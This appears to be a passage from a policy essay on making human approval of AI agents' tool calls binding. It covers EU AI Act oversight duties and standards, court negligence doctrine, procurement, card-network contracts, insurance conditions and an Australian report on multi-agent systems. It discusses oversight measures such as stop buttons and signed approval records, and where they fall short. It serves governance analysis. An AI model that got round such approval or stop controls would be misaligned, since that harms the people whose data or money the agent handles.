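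- understand the system's limits and monitor its operation
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Gardhouse and colleagues object that this assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and can stop or undo it. An automatic switch works only if somebody foresaw the emergency, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist after a payment to a fraudster. They are right about reversal but too pessimistic about stopping, which is hard mainly for work the agent has already handed to other companies. A protocol with a firm stop command would help with that.

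More seriously, Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on a provider's customers, whom the Act calls deployers, to implement the provider's oversight measures. Providers must build in these measures or tell deployers what to set up. Deployers must monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it, but they might never switch on an approval screen that the provider has built.

The standards also leave companies much discretion. The accuracy standard, for example, gives methods and general metrics but sets no threshold that an agent must reach. Providers mostly assess their own compliance, and only some systems need an outside assessment.

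A separate code of practice, published in July 2025, covers the makers of general-purpose models. By mid-2026, 24 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It lists communication protocols, ways of identifying systems and incident-monitoring tools among possible safeguards for agents, but requires none of them. This list is probably the closest EU rules come to mentioning what AAIF does.

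#### Could MCP enter this route?

Under EU law, only texts adopted by the European standards bodies can become harmonised standards, so MCP can't become one directly. But one of those bodies can include a foundation's specification in its own standard, as happened with web accessibility. W3C, which is also not an official standards body, wrote guidelines for making websites usable by people with disabilities. The European bodies included version 2.1 of the guidelines in the standard EN 301 549. In 2018 the Commission published a reference to that standard, and public bodies that followed it gained a presumption of compliance with EU accessibility law.

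W3C released WCAG 2.2 in October 2023, but two years later the European standard, EN 301 549, still relied on version 2.1. MCP changes much faster than web guidelines, so copying the whole protocol into a standard would be a mistake. A better option would be for prEN 18229-1, the JTC 21 draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, to accept a signed approval record as one way to meet part of Article 14. MCP and A2A could both supply such a record, and the rest of each protocol could still change.

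If standardisation fails, the Commission can write binding "common specifications" itself, and it could borrow from MCP. It can also approve specifications from industry groups for use in public tenders, as it did for IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. The group must be a non-profit membership organisation with an open, consensus-based process. AAIF might qualify, but the veto held by two Anthropic employees would be an obvious ground for objection.

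#### Courts

A court can give weight to a specification that no law mentions. In US negligence cases, an industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that had no working radios to receive the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

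MCP recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call. Someone whose data an agent deleted could cite this as proof that the industry knew about the precaution. The maker of the host application would reply that the recommendation uses the word SHOULD and that its customer accepted the terms of service. Nobody can be sure how a judge would decide, and a settlement would leave no precedent. New EU product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, make it easier for individuals to claim compensation for certain kinds of damage, but companies can't claim under them.

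### Governments and companies as buyers

A buyer can make a requirement binding without changing any law, by refusing to buy products that don't meet it. The US government has done this with software security. In May 2021 an executive order called for safer software in federal agencies, and by September 2022 the White House budget office had told agencies to use only software whose makers declared that they followed NIST's guidance on secure development. This made voluntary guidance a condition of selling to the world's largest buyer. A new administration can remove procurement rules as quickly as they were introduced, and in January 2026 the budget office withdrew the instruction and left agencies to decide for themselves.

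The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's work on agents to follow a similar path. The firm advises financial institutions to take part early, before the resulting standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions.

Private contracts can last longer. The best precedent for agents is probably PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies set up a council in 2006 to run it. Shops follow the standard because their contracts with banks require it, and a shop without such a contract can't take cards. Visa is now a Gold member of AAIF. Card companies could require agents to show proof of approval in the same way, and they have a reason to because they bear part of the cost of fraud.

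Passing a PCI DSS assessment does not guarantee that a company's systems are secure. The US retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within three months attackers had stolen the details of about 40 million cards from its systems. Card companies are also concerned with protecting cards, and have no particular reason to care whether an agent deletes someone's photographs.

Buyers of agents are beginning to ask for controls. In late February 2026, the research firm Forrester polled 47 technology vendors about "agent control planes", its term for software that governs agents from outside the systems that build and run them. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) reports that 40% of the vendors, or about 19, said customers were explicitly requesting such a product or an equivalent, in formal tenders or otherwise. These vendors hope to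 sell such products, and Forrester named the category itself, but their answers are still some evidence that customers want more than the protocols provide.

Those customers have no common standard to put in the contract. Forrester found no standard way for a control product to notify agents from different suppliers that a class of actions now needs human approval. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI can record what an agent did, but they were still experimental and couldn't show which company policy applied.

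Many buyers don't know they depend on MCP. Duraphe points out in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that nobody buys MCP or evaluates it as a product. Other products are built on it, and the people responsible for governance may never have seen its name. A contract that only demands "MCP support" would get the buyer compatibility and little else. The buyer has to name the approval extension, require that it be on by default, and secure the right to export the records.

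### Insurers

Insurers can impose conditions each time a policy comes up for renewal. When ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many cyber insurers began to insist on multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The insurer Travelers enforced this condition in 2022 by suing to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had overstated its use of multi-factor login on its application. The company agreed to the cancellation within two months.

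The same could happen with agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines a standard for agents called AIUC-1 with audits and insurance. One of the standard's requirements is to restrict unsafe tool calls. Unlike anyone at AAIF, an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a direct reason to check whether the restrictions work.

Insurers can also decline the risk. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion gives the customer a reason to be careful but doesn't specify which precautions to take. Insurers also have few years of claims involving AI agents, so they can't yet say how much an approval step reduces losses. They could measure this if approval records became common.

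### The Australian report: who is able to act

Australia's government commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, published in August 2026, partly to help policymakers see where voluntary action is not enough. The report sorts agent systems by how much governance their owners share and discusses who could act on each risk. Reid and colleagues state that it makes no policy recommendations, and the government has not committed to any course of action.

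| Setting | Who governs | What could make an approval rule binding there |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation runs every agent | Its own policy, or a condition from its insurer or regulator |
| Federated | Several organisations share a platform under agreed rules | The platform's terms, or contracts between members |
| Open | Agents meet on public infrastructure that no one governs | Common protocols backed by law or by widely used services |

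The first two columns follow Reid and colleagues, and the third applies their scheme to the mechanisms described here. In the open setting, a bank that wants proof of approval can enforce this only by refusing requests that lack it.

The report comes closest to making a recommendation in its section on accountability, where Reid and colleagues write that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for it. Some of their other advice applies ordinary business practice to agents, such as never letting the same actor both start and approve an important action. The consumer group's rule that a language model must not give the approval is a version of this practice.

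They also found that few companies were deliberately connecting agents to each other in mid-2026. Most used agents internally, or gave outward-facing agents narrow tasks under strict limits. Rules for the open setting could therefore still be in place before most agents operate there. Consumers are the exception, since they can run agents such as OpenClaw without a risk department's approval.

### Comparing the mechanisms

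The times below are rough, and several rest on a single precedent.

| Mechanism | Who can trigger it | How fast it works | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification mark tied to tests | AAIF's board, with tests from the project's maintainers | Perhaps one to two years. Certified Kubernetes came 28 months after version 1.0 | AAIF's board or the maintainers |
| NIST guidance | NIST | Months for a post, more than a year for an overlay | NIST's leadership or the White House |
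| Harmonised EU standard | The European Commission, by a request | More than three years so far for the AI Act | National standards bodies by vote, or the Commission |
| EU common specification | The Commission, if standardisation fails | Unknown, since none exists for AI | EU member states |
| Court ruling | An injured person or company | Years | Either side, by settling |
| Public procurement | A government or a single agency | The next tender, or 16 months for the US software rule | A later government |
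| Large customer's contract | One bank, retailer or card company | The next contract | A supplier that the customer can't replace |
| Insurance condition | One insurer | The next annual renewal | Competitors that offer cover without the condition |

Customers and insurers can act fastest, and each can act alone. But they reach only the companies they deal with, and they protect outsiders only when harm to those outsiders also costs them money. EU law applies to every company that sells a high-risk system in Europe, but it depends on several bodies acting in turn, and any of them can delay it.

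The consumer group could start with a single bank. If the bank's MCP server rejected irreversible calls without proof of approval, makers of host applications would have to support the extension or lose access to the bank's customers. The bank would risk losing customers to a competitor whose server didn't require proof. Several banks could act together, but they would first have to check competition law. A regulator could remove this competitive risk by requiring the same of every bank. It would need a published text and a test to refer to, which the extension and its conformance test would already provide.
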